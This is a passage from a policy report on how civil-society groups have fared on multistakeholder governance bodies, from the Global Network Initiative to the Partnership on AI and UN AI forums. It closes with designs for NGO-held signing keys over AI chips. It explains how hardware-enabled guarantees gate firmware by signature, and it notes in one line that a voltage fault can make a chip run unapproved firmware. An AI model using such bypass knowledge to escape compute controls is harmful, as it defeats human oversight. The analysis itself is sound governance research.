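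EFF also did not believe that auditors, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had created in secret. The gag orders that stopped companies from telling NGOs the truth applied to their conversations with auditors too. When it announced its exit, EFF cited a "fundamental breakdown in confidence" that the companies could speak freely about their privacy and security systems.

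Before the leaks, the foundation was already concerned that such a mixed group might not be able to take positions quickly and clearly enough. It planned to work with companies directly and publish what it knew under its own name, with its own caveats. It also promised to keep sharing information with the initiative and said it supported other groups' decisions to stay.

The Global Network Initiative had already recognised the gag orders as a problem, and in September it had asked the 21 governments of the Freedom Online Coalition, which included the United States and Britain, to report on their surveillance demands and let companies do the same. After the exit it pursued this in the US Congress. In *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013), it welcomed a call for reform by six technology companies and argued that new laws should also protect people outside the United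 States. Three weeks later it joined companies and campaigners in an open letter to congressional leaders that welcomed the USA FREEDOM Act, according to its *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013).

These efforts addressed the gag orders that had caused EFF's complaint, but only governments could lift them. Meanwhile, the initiative continued its assessments, and in January 2014 its board found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were complying with its principles.

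In 2015, Congress passed a version of the USA FREEDOM Act that let companies publish the number of national security orders they had received, in broad ranges, but not what the orders required. This gave the public some idea of the scale of the demands, but NGOs still could not tell whether a particular company had weakened a particular product. EFF did not return, and New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights gave up its membership in February 2016 (Labowitz and Posner 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

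### Why others stayed

Other human rights organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Committee to Protect Journalists, remained members, perhaps because of benefits that EFF described in its letter. EFF gave initiatives like this one much of the credit for making internet companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. Many large companies were publishing reports on government demands, and members were dealing faster with urgent human rights cases on their services. This praise is fairly good evidence because EFF was leaving, although it had helped to found the initiative and had reason to think well of its early years.

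Much of this work does not depend on knowing about secret American orders. A press freedom group can ask a company to restore a journalist's account or to explain how police in a particular country use a new law, and the company can often answer. EFF's work depended more on the security of the companies' products, which was the subject the companies were least free to discuss.

### What a seat-holder may lawfully know

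Suppose ten companies ask an NGO to endorse their privacy practices. Two have received secret orders to weaken their products, and the law forbids them to say so. The assessors get the same assurances from all ten. If the NGO endorses them all, it misleads the users of two companies, and if it refuses them all, it treats eight honest companies unfairly. More votes on the board would not help the NGO, because it does not know which two companies to vote against.

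Giving the NGO's representative a security clearance would solve only part of the problem. The representative could learn which two companies had received orders but could not tell colleagues or the public. Even refusing to endorse those two could reveal the orders, so the representative might have to endorse all ten companies or none. The two NGO delegates on the UNAIDS search committee faced a milder version of this problem.

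An NGO can sometimes get around secrecy by finding evidence elsewhere. Private guards work among people who may see what they do, which is why ICoCA's team could talk to residents at North Mara and why the new EU project trains local NGOs. But people whose email a government reads usually never find out. When outsiders can't see the work and its details are secret, as may be the case in some AI data centres, a seat-holder has to rely on what the company is free to disclose.

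## Civil-society seats on AI bodies so far

Like the Global Network Initiative, the Partnership on AI has both technology companies and non-profit organisations on its board. Its founders in September 2016 included Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It publishes research and voluntary guidance on building and using AI.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from non-profits and companies, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. If the board decides by simple majority and everyone attends, neither half can outvote the other. Non-profits thus have a larger share of the votes than civil society has at the Global Fund, EITI or ICoCA.

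Directors approve the partnership's overall strategy and every application to join, but they do not decide what a project concludes. This rule keeps companies from suppressing research that threatens their profits, and it also prevents a non-profit director from calling a board vote on whether the partnership should oppose a product.

The non-profit half of Partnership on AI's board also includes people from outside civil society. Six other directors joined the board alongside Apple's in January 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). One was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, which was a non-profit but was building AI itself. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later change under which that half of the board represents "public benefit entities", including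 universities and public bodies. The board's current chair, Jatin Aythora, runs research at the BBC. Its vice-chairs come from the bank Capital One and the AI Equity Lab, according to a March 2026 announcement by Partnership on AI.

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the rest, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects, which limits their influence over any one project. But the partnership would lose more than half its income if all the companies left, and little or none if an NGO did.

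### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. It wrote in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It had not found that the partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. The letter gives no example of a company ignoring advice, and a year is a short time to change a large company. Still, Access Now had seen the partnership from the inside and had joined in order to influence companies.

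The letter also described a policy disagreement: Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The partnership had taken positions on other subjects, and had opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

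By then the partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Several, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and EFF, had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The NGOs' numbers did not help them because members only contribute to decisions, which the partnership itself makes.

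Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a competition to detect deepfakes, which shows that companies would join a project, but that is easier than giving up a product. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies but declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its position papers, so the NGOs' influence on those is also hard to trace.

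The partnership now has 142 partners, according to Partnership on AI's *Our Partners*. The list in its 2025 annual report includes the ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19 and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The largest corporate members, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are still on it, but Anthropic is not. Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF and Human Rights Watch, which are among the best-known human rights groups and were all members in 2020, are also missing. The last three may have let their memberships lapse rather than left in protest.

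### The facial recognition talks

Privacy groups had already tried to negotiate limits on facial recognition with companies, in talks convened by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA announced the talks in December 2013 and held the first meeting in February 2014. It wanted the participants to write a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct for commercial uses, according to its *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*.

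The talks broke down over consent. The privacy groups wanted an opt-in rule, under which a company could put people in a facial recognition database only if they agreed. Companies would not accept the rule even for the most extreme case, in which a firm people have never heard of tracks them along a public street and identifies them by name. Europe, Illinois and Texas already required opt-in for commercial systems, according to EFF.

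Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown University privacy scholar who took part in the talks, blamed the trade associations. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only for customers who opted in, while their associations defended a weaker position. If he was right, the privacy groups might have got further by negotiating with the companies directly.

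In June 2015 all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew together from the NTIA facial recognition talks. EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) has nine signatories. Eight signed for organisations, including EFF, the ACLU and the Consumer Federation of America, and the ninth, Bedoya, listed his university post only for identification. EFF's own announcement, however, counts nine organisations. The signatories said they hoped the withdrawal would lead people to reconsider whether such talks could produce effective privacy rules.

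NTIA held three more meetings. On 15 June 2016 the participants ended the process, and "a group of stakeholders" agreed on a document. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* contains general guidelines that companies decide how to apply. Most of the recommendations only "encourage" companies to take steps such as publishing a policy or putting up a notice where cameras are in use. Companies are to "consider" whether people enrol voluntarily, but the guidelines do not recommend obtaining consent. The guidelines exclude security uses, such as spotting shoplifters, and software that only counts visitors or estimates their age and gender.

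The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) pointed out that the guidelines did not even encourage companies to let people review, correct or delete their data. The federation thought the result vindicated the decision to leave the talks and was an argument for legislation. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, welcomed the guidelines and said the talks had left it better informed, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*.

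The walkout probably made little difference to the text. When the groups left, an industry participant predicted that the others could still agree on transparency, notice, data security and some control over the sharing of data. The final document covers all four. The groups might have won firmer wording on these points by staying, but in 16 months they had not changed the companies' position on consent. Leaving kept their names off the document. Two of the organisations that walked out, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, are now partners in the Partnership on AI, so leaving did not shut them out of other processes.

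### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. Neither covers military AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

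Civil society has no seats of its own on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Some members come from civil society, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and the journalist Maria Ressa chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All members serve in a personal capacity. They contribute to the panel's report but have no vote on policy.

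### The UN's Global Dialogue

Civil society can speak at the Global Dialogue but cannot vote. Over 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that NGOs may register for each session and may be able to send written comments beforehand, but a place at one session does not guarantee a place at the next.

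The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Both pairs so far have been ambassadors to the UN. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so it has less political weight, but the co-chairs can include an NGO's point without every government's agreement. The second pair will also consult governments to reach "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The co-chairs must take other contributions into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed.

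Civil society used what access it had. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that it sent more written submissions than any other group. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international NGO network, gave a keynote during the governments' segment (APC, 2026). Speaking time was scarcer at a preparatory consultation in March. In *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Davies (2026) thanked a University of Sheffield researcher for sharing a slot.

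Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, thought the Dialogue had brought arguments long familiar to NGOs into a high-level meeting of governments. They also found that it had no formal way for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape its conclusions, and no power to enforce anything.

Five civil-society coalitions and projects then wrote a joint report, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and several other uses of AI. They also asked for help with visas, a share of the plenary speaking slots, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and a way to contribute for those who could not take the floor. These requests suggest that many NGOs, particularly from poorer countries, had found it hard to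 use the access they already had.

Civil society will find bans harder to win than speaking slots. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on human rights law. Governments were closer to agreement on wider access to AI, but Aneja and Gupta criticised them for treating access as good in itself. The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and the General Assembly may then review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

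### The AI summits

Civil-society groups take part by invitation in the AI summits that governments have hosted since Britain's in 2023. The summits have no permanent board on which an NGO could hold a seat, and governments sign the declarations.

Before India's summit in February 2026, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at the National Law University Delhi started a project to increase civil society's impact there. MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) describes the project's aim as elevating underrepresented voices. The project held discussions during the summit and a follow-up in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the UN Dialogue ended, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Such meetings help NGOs coordinate and reach officials, but give them no part in deciding what a summit adopts.

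### Company boards and trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects part of the company's board, according to *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's essay on making AI companies more democratic. The UN bodies and the summits do not give civil society this kind of binding power. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders and have no financial stake in the company, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Taps Former California Supreme Court Justice for AI Oversight Board*.

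The trustees, however, serve as individuals and do not represent organisations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, when he became a trustee, but he already planned to leave Carnegie in July 2026. He holds the trusteeship personally, so it does not pass to Carnegie's next president. The trust also votes on who directs the company, and the directors it chooses decide with the rest of the board whether to release a model.

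OpenAI's non-profit parent is not part of civil society, because it exists to control an AI company. Its formal control also proved fragile. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but employees and investors objected, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

*Shared Code* proposes stronger rights for outsiders. For example, a council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on a company's board, or an outside organisation could hold a "golden share" that would let it stop specific violations of the company's mission. The essay cites Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent for such councils, but that board consists of appointed experts who rule on the content of Meta's social networks, not on its AI models.

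No civil-society group is publicly known to hold a binding vote over whether a company trains or releases a frontier model, or over how much compute it may use, so an NGO with a compute key would be the first known to have one.

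## What the cases share and where they differ

Outside AI, civil society already has binding votes at the Global Fund, EITI, FSC and ICoCA. At UNAIDS and in the Kimberley Process, it can only take part in discussion but has still influenced decisions. The table compares these six bodies with the Global Network Initiative and the Partnership on AI. The blocking figures assume that every member attends. A dash means there is too little evidence for an answer. For ICoCA and the Partnership on AI, the payment column lists each body's main funders because it is unclear who covers the NGOs' own costs.

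| Body | Formal right | Share of votes | Allies needed to block | Who fills the seat | Who pays for it | Clearest decision changed | After a walkout or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Vote | 3 of 20 | 1 developing-country member | Each constituency | Partly the fund | Evaluation plan sent back in 2026 | No known exit |
| UNAIDS | Speak and draft | None | 1 government under consensus, 11 in a written ballot | Sitting delegates, with board approval | UNAIDS | Guidance on sex work rewritten by 2009 | One NGO left in 2022, and the delegation sought a successor |
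| Kimberley Process | Observe, speak and propose | None | 1 government | The NGO coalition, at governments' invitation | An EU grant (in 2016) | Marange exports held up for about two years | Exports allowed in 2011; small gains on transparency by 2013 |
| EITI | Vote, counted by group | 5 of 21 | None, if 4 of the 5 agree | NGOs nominate, all members elect | – | Azerbaijan suspended in 2017 | NGOs' nominees elected in 2016, nomination guidelines reviewed |
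| FSC | Veto for each chamber | Two thirds, across two chambers | None, if half of one chamber agrees | NGOs join as members | – | Intact-forest rule of 2014 | Voting stopped in 2014 until the social chamber returned; no clear gain from later exits |
| ICoCA | Vote, counted by group | 4 of 12 | None, if 3 of the 4 agree | NGO members elect | Governments and companies | Extra human rights checks before certification | No known walkout |
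| Global Network Initiative | Seats on a shared board | – | – | – | – | – | EFF left in 2013; lobbying against gag orders continued |
| Partnership on AI | Vote | Half, shared with universities and public bodies | None, if the whole non-profit half agrees | – | Companies and philanthropy | – | No known change of policy after Access Now left in 2020 |

Civil society did not change any of these decisions alone. Governments held up the Marange exports, UNAIDS staff rewrote the guidance on sex work, and companies voted for the forest rule. The table is also biased toward influence that left a public trace.

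### Studies of many bodies

The broadest study is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Over ten years its researchers interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules from 40 initiatives. MSI Integrity chose initiatives that set international standards for companies or governments and affect human rights. EITI, FSC, ICoCA and the Global Network Initiative are among them, but the Global Fund, UNAIDS and the Kimberley Process are not.

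Almost all the initiatives had both companies and civil society on their main decision-making body. Only five (13%) had members from affected communities, and none gave those communities a majority. MSI Integrity's *The New Regulators* (2018), an earlier report on the same database, found that 49% involved affected communities in at least one of their activities. Most initiatives that involve these communities therefore seem to do so without giving them a seat on the main decision-making body.

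The 2020 report concluded that the "grand experiment has failed" as a way of protecting human rights, though it described the initiatives as useful for building trust and learning. It based this conclusion partly on missing safeguards. Almost a third of the initiatives had no complaints procedure of their own, and of the 27 that had one, only seven disclosed the outcomes of individual complaints. Of the 18 that could discipline their members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled.

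These counts are good evidence of how the initiatives work but weaker evidence of their results. In the previous five years, only five of the twenty oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect. This lack of measurement undermines the initiatives' claims of success but also makes failure hard to prove. MSI Integrity was also turning to promoting an alternative, companies that workers and communities own and govern.

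*Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism* (Lambin, Yeates and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of health funds, compared the Global Fund with Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Financing Facility, which supports the health of women, children and adolescents. Gavi has one civil-society seat on a board of 28, for a constituency of more than 4,000 organisations, and its board decides by consensus. The Global Financing Facility gives NGOs and young people non-voting seats. The researchers judged all three funds undemocratic by standards that donors and developing countries had agreed.

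The study's evidence on NGOs is mostly second-hand, because its fifteen interviews were with eight current or former fund officials and seven outside experts. One Global Fund official said that NGOs often ask for more power on the board, including a veto. The study also counts five seats for recipient countries on the Global Fund's board, but the bylaws provide seven, so it overstates how outnumbered those countries are.

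Capacity4dev's *Towards Meaningful Civil Society Participation at the International Level* summarises an OECD working paper of the same name by Bozzini and Pascual Dapena (2025), who compared more than 25 ways international bodies involve civil society and drew on interviews with more than 40 experts and practitioners. They recommend clear legal provisions, so that participation does not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The Kimberley coalition, which attends because governments "intend to invite" it, would benefit from such a provision. UNAIDS's NGOs already have one but still worry about governments reopening it.

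### The Busan partnership

The closest study of a single body concerns the Global Partnership for Effective Development Cooperation, which donors, developing countries, NGOs and companies created after a 2011 aid forum in Busan, South Korea. Civil society and trade unions have seats on its steering committee, formally on the same footing as governments. *De jure and de facto inclusivity in global governance* (Taggart and Haug, 2024) compares these rights on paper with what participants experienced. Taggart and Haug drew on 97 interviews, ten of them with civil society, and on their own work in the partnership's secretariat.

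NGO representatives praised the formal structure, but some called their participation tokenistic. One said that NGOs "are consulted to death" while governments and donors decide. At the first high-level meeting, in Mexico City in 2014, NGO delegates put on Mexican wrestling masks before the final plenary to protest the large role given to companies, among other things. Some NGOs in Latin America valued the seat because formal invitations to the partnership helped them get informal access to their own governments, whose officials then asked them for advice.

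Taggart's *A Decade Since Busan* (2022) had already covered the same partnership through 60 interviews and six months as a trainee in its secretariat. The two articles share some quotations, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to two. Both rely on participants' accounts of their influence, although the authors could check some of these accounts against their own observations.

All of these studies are limited because bodies that admit NGOs differ from those that do not. Kimberley brought NGOs in when the diamond industry feared a boycott, and FSC had NGOs among its first supporters. A body that never needed NGOs might treat an NGO seat differently. A better test would compare one body before and after NGOs gained a right, such as a vote. The Global Fund comes closest, because its Communities delegation sat on the board without a vote until June 2004 and with one afterwards. But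 the board's minutes mostly leave out who said what, so outsiders cannot measure the difference.

The studies are therefore most useful for showing how a seat can fail or succeed, but they cannot establish how often one would succeed somewhere new.

### The voting rule

If voting rules explained influence, civil society should achieve the most at EITI and ICoCA, where its votes carry far more weight than at the Global Fund. Voting rules clearly mattered at FSC in 2022, when the social and environmental chambers blocked a change to the expulsion rules.

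UNAIDS is the clearest case against this explanation. Its NGOs have no vote, but they helped to change the guidance on sex work and regularly sit on the small groups that prepare major decisions. ICoCA's civil-society directors have far stronger rights, yet the association took eleven years to carry out its first field review.

According to MSI Integrity, one reason votes achieve less than hoped is that reformers need a majority or a consensus to change anything, while members who like things as they are can delay, which uses up the NGOs' limited money and staff. A vote is therefore more useful for blocking a decision than for getting one passed.

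### Allies among governments

Marange is the best evidence that allies matter. The coalition had no vote, and exports stayed on hold for as long as some governments objected to them. Allies also mattered in the Busan partnership, where NGOs and other non-state members campaigned for nearly seven years for their own co-chair, against opposition from developing countries that feared domination by non-state voices. They succeeded in 2019 because the EU and Germany supported them, according to Taggart and Haug.

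Those alliances changed with the issue. *A Decade Since Busan* describes how donors wanted to turn the partnership into a looser forum for sharing knowledge, while NGOs and developing countries together defended its regular monitoring of whether donors and recipients keep their promises. But developing countries were much less keen on letting NGOs hold them to account.

In 2025, the governments that sided with the Kimberley coalition could block a narrow definition of conflict diamonds but could not pass the broader one the coalition wanted. At FSC, where governments have no chamber, Greenpeace won the forest rule without them, though it needed companies' support.

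NGOs had an ally in every success, partly because none of the eight bodies is known to give them enough votes to pass a decision alone. The presence of allies is more useful for explaining why one NGO campaign succeeded and another failed in the same body, as in the two phases of the Marange dispute.

### Information and money

In the two 2006 investigations of the diamond trade, the NGOs had good evidence against both Brazil and Venezuela, but only Brazil's government was willing to act on it. At the Global Network Initiative, EFF's technical expertise did not help against secret orders.

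Evidence seems almost necessary for influence, though it is not enough. The NGOs at UNAIDS had a strong case on sex work because sex workers' own organisations supplied it. A delegate who knows only what the body's staff have sent out can object to a proposal but will find it harder to show that it rests on a mistake.

Money affects who can do this work. At EITI, civil-society representatives based outside rich countries missed more committee meetings than their colleagues. Lambin and colleagues report that Gavi now pays for staff to coordinate its civil-society constituency and has supported moving the hosting of the constituency from the global North to Amref, a health NGO in Nairobi. A donor representative in the Busan partnership said that "the person or the organisation with the gold makes the rules".

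The Busan partnership also shows that money alone does not ensure participation. Business associations could afford to attend, but they saw little benefit and took part irregularly. One business representative called the partnership "just another forum". NGOs had less money but took part much more consistently, organising themselves through a network based in Manila.

The source of the money can matter as much as the amount. Lambin and colleagues point to a conflict of interest when NGOs that are supposed to hold a government to account also run programmes with the Global Fund's money, and they cite a study that found this weakened NGOs' oversight in Peru. UNAIDS pays for its NGO delegation's support office, but the delegation still called for new leadership in 2018. The UNAIDS delegates were criticising the secretariat that funded them, whereas the NGOs in Peru risked losing income from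 their own programmes. There is too little evidence to tell how often funding keeps NGOs quiet, because withheld criticism is hard to find.

### The threat to leave

A threat to leave is effective when the other members cannot easily continue without whoever makes it. Civil society's empty seats in Lima were a problem for EITI's new chair, whereas the Kimberley plenaries could go ahead without the coalition.

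The Busan partnership was damaged when China, India and Brazil refused to take part. Western donors had wanted above all to bring these countries in, and began to lose interest themselves. Taggart and Haug were surprised that the damage came from the members with the most capacity, not the least. NGOs kept attending, and some thought the partnership would hold donors to account better without the three countries.

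Companies had the more credible threat at FSC in 2025 because they could give up certification in the Amazon. The environmental chamber accepted a looser forest rule that it had the votes to block.

The threat to leave and the right to block therefore both depend on whether the other members need the NGO's agreement. This explains more of the record than formal votes do, but it does not explain UNAIDS well, because the programme could have revised its guidance without the NGOs' agreement. There, persuasion by people who knew the subject seems to have been enough.

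### Leaving or staying

In *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Bennett Freeman, who helped to found the Global Network Initiative and represented Oxfam on EITI's first board, replied to MSI Integrity and argued that NGOs should stay in multistakeholder initiatives. Freeman said the founders of these initiatives had never meant them to replace governments, only to set a first standard where governments would not act. Freeman admitted serious flaws, including governments' harassment of activists involved in EITI, but wanted NGOs to press for reform from within while also campaigning for laws.

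The FSC case offers some support for this view. Fern left in 2011, while Greenpeace, which had signed the same demands, stayed and won the intact-forest rule three years later. Fern, Global Witness, IMPACT and Access Now are not known to have won what they had asked of the bodies they left.

The argument for leaving begins with the resources that membership takes up. MSI Integrity found that NGOs had withdrawn from initiatives for this reason, as well as over inaction and ineffectiveness. An NGO that leaves can spend the time on its own investigations, as Global Witness did, or on campaigning for legislation. It also keeps its name off results it disagrees with, as the privacy groups did in the American talks on facial recognition.

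The comparison between NGOs that left and those that stayed is somewhat unfair. NGOs tend to leave after losing, so one would expect poor results afterwards whether or not leaving was a mistake. Fern objected mainly to carbon offsets, which Greenpeace's forest rule did not address. Greenpeace's success was also partly reversed in 2025, when members loosened the rule.

Organisations that stay do not work in isolation from those that leave. Partnership Africa Canada stayed in the Kimberley Process when Global Witness left, and won small gains on transparency while its former ally criticised the scheme from outside. In 2017 Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left too. Greenpeace combined the two approaches when Greenpeace International left FSC and four of its national offices remained members.

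On balance, civil-society groups have won more changes inside these bodies by staying, and the benefits of leaving have come mostly outside them. Short walkouts did better than permanent exits in two cases, at FSC in Seville and at EITI in Lima, where civil society's absence stopped the meeting or made it an embarrassment. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Kimberley walkout in Kinshasa failed. An NGO has the strongest reason to leave when a body uses the NGO's name to support claims the NGO cannot check, which was close to EFF's position in 2013.

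### Whether a seat mostly serves others

Critics of these bodies argue that NGOs give them credibility and get little in return. MSI Integrity wrote that the initiatives seem legitimate because they include groups that might act as watchdogs, but that those groups lack the money and votes to do so. The resulting labels can mislead. According to MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020), Fairtrade International and the Rainforest Alliance certified tea from workers who earned as little as $0.14 a day.

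The opposing argument is that seats also give civil society some leverage. EITI, replying to an earlier MSI Integrity report, said that power relations change over time and that space for civil society had generally opened up. EITI was judging its own work, and Azerbaijan is a strong counterexample. But the board suspended Azerbaijan, which then lost the reputational benefit of membership. *A Decade Since Busan* treats the Busan partnership as a place where participants fight over the rules, with results that depend on their strength, rather than as either a legitimate partnership or disguised domination.

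NGO seats may not always make a body look more legitimate, though both sides assume they do. Taggart and Haug cite research by Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte in which formal inclusion did not always have a statistically significant link with people's belief in an institution's legitimacy. If the link is weak, the critics may overestimate what companies and governments gain from the seats, and NGOs may overestimate how much legitimacy they can threaten to withdraw.

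Whether the seats do more for the body or for the NGOs differs from one body to another. In the Kimberley Process, governments have kept issuing certificates after both NGOs that helped start the scheme left, and have rejected most of the coalition's main demands. Since the Marange agreement of 2011, the seats there have probably done more for the scheme's reputation than for the NGOs' aims. That criticism is much weaker at FSC, where NGOs have written some rules and defeated others, although their support also benefits FSC's label. UNAIDS's delegates have had less formal power but have changed texts that matter to the people they represent.

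The Partnership on AI is harder to defend, because there is little public evidence that its NGO members changed what companies do. For ICoCA and the Global Network Initiative, the relevant evidence is mostly in confidential audits and assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those reviews have led companies to treat people better, or whether the NGOs have lent credibility to companies that did not deserve it.

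## What the record means for an NGO key over AI compute

In all eight bodies, the members' decisions had to be carried out by people, who sometimes failed to do so. FSC's members voted in 2017 to protect the integrity of certification, but companies went on paying their own inspectors. With a compute key, the chip would apply the decision, so an NGO that withheld a required signature would not have to persuade an auditor or a government to act on its refusal.

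### How a key would work

The most detailed designs are in three 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, beginning with the overview by Petrie and colleagues. The designs rely on digital signatures. Each keyholder signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign.

The factory would seal each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out, so it could block work that broke the rules. During assembly, the factory would also store the public keys of everyone entitled to approve new rules.

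Suppose the keyholders want to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size without a safety test. Engineers write the rule into firmware, the low-level code that controls the guarantee processor. Each keyholder examines the code and either signs it or declines. The chip's owner then loads the new firmware along with the signatures, and the guarantee processor checks them against the stored public keys. If there are enough valid signatures, it installs the new rule; otherwise the old rules stay in force. Petrie and Aarne (2025) add in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that different types of update could need approval from different parties.

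A signature is a short piece of data that anyone can copy, so an NGO could sign once for all the chips in the scheme without visiting a data centre.

An owner who disliked a new rule might not install it, so each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, measured by a clock inside the enclosure. The chip would then lock until its owner installed a current update. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret data inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

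### What exists so far

Companies already use some of the parts an NGO key would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks its firmware for a valid signature using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Intel has sold processors with features that a licence unlocks. The cryptography for requiring several signatures is also well established. In the Nvidia and Intel products, however, the manufacturer decides what to sign.

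Nobody has built a chip that gives several parties joint control over AI training. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale, from usable by governments now to speculative. Joint control of training runs got the lowest rating. Ansari found no prototype, and no settled answer to who should sign or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. The flexHEG design was one step higher, meaning that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for prototypes.

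Even a finished design would take years to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the hardware to its chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would therefore finish replacing the older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034. Installing new firmware on existing chips would be quicker but less secure, because an attacker with physical access can disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a signature, and the chip may then run unapproved firmware.

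The hardware rules that US lawmakers are considering are much more modest. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress in November 2026, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them. Tracking would show a government where a chip is but would not give anyone a say over what the chip runs.

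### Who would hold the keys

Few people have proposed giving keys to civil society. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third flexHEG paper, Aarne and Petrie expect the keyholders to be major states or groups of states. They suggest that smaller states could share a key and that some non-state bodies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote, but their example of such bodies is large multinational companies.

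Other proposals also favour official bodies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests regulators, independent auditors or an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would put a council led by the United States and China in charge of limits on AI training, and would keep the number of decision-makers small so they could act quickly.

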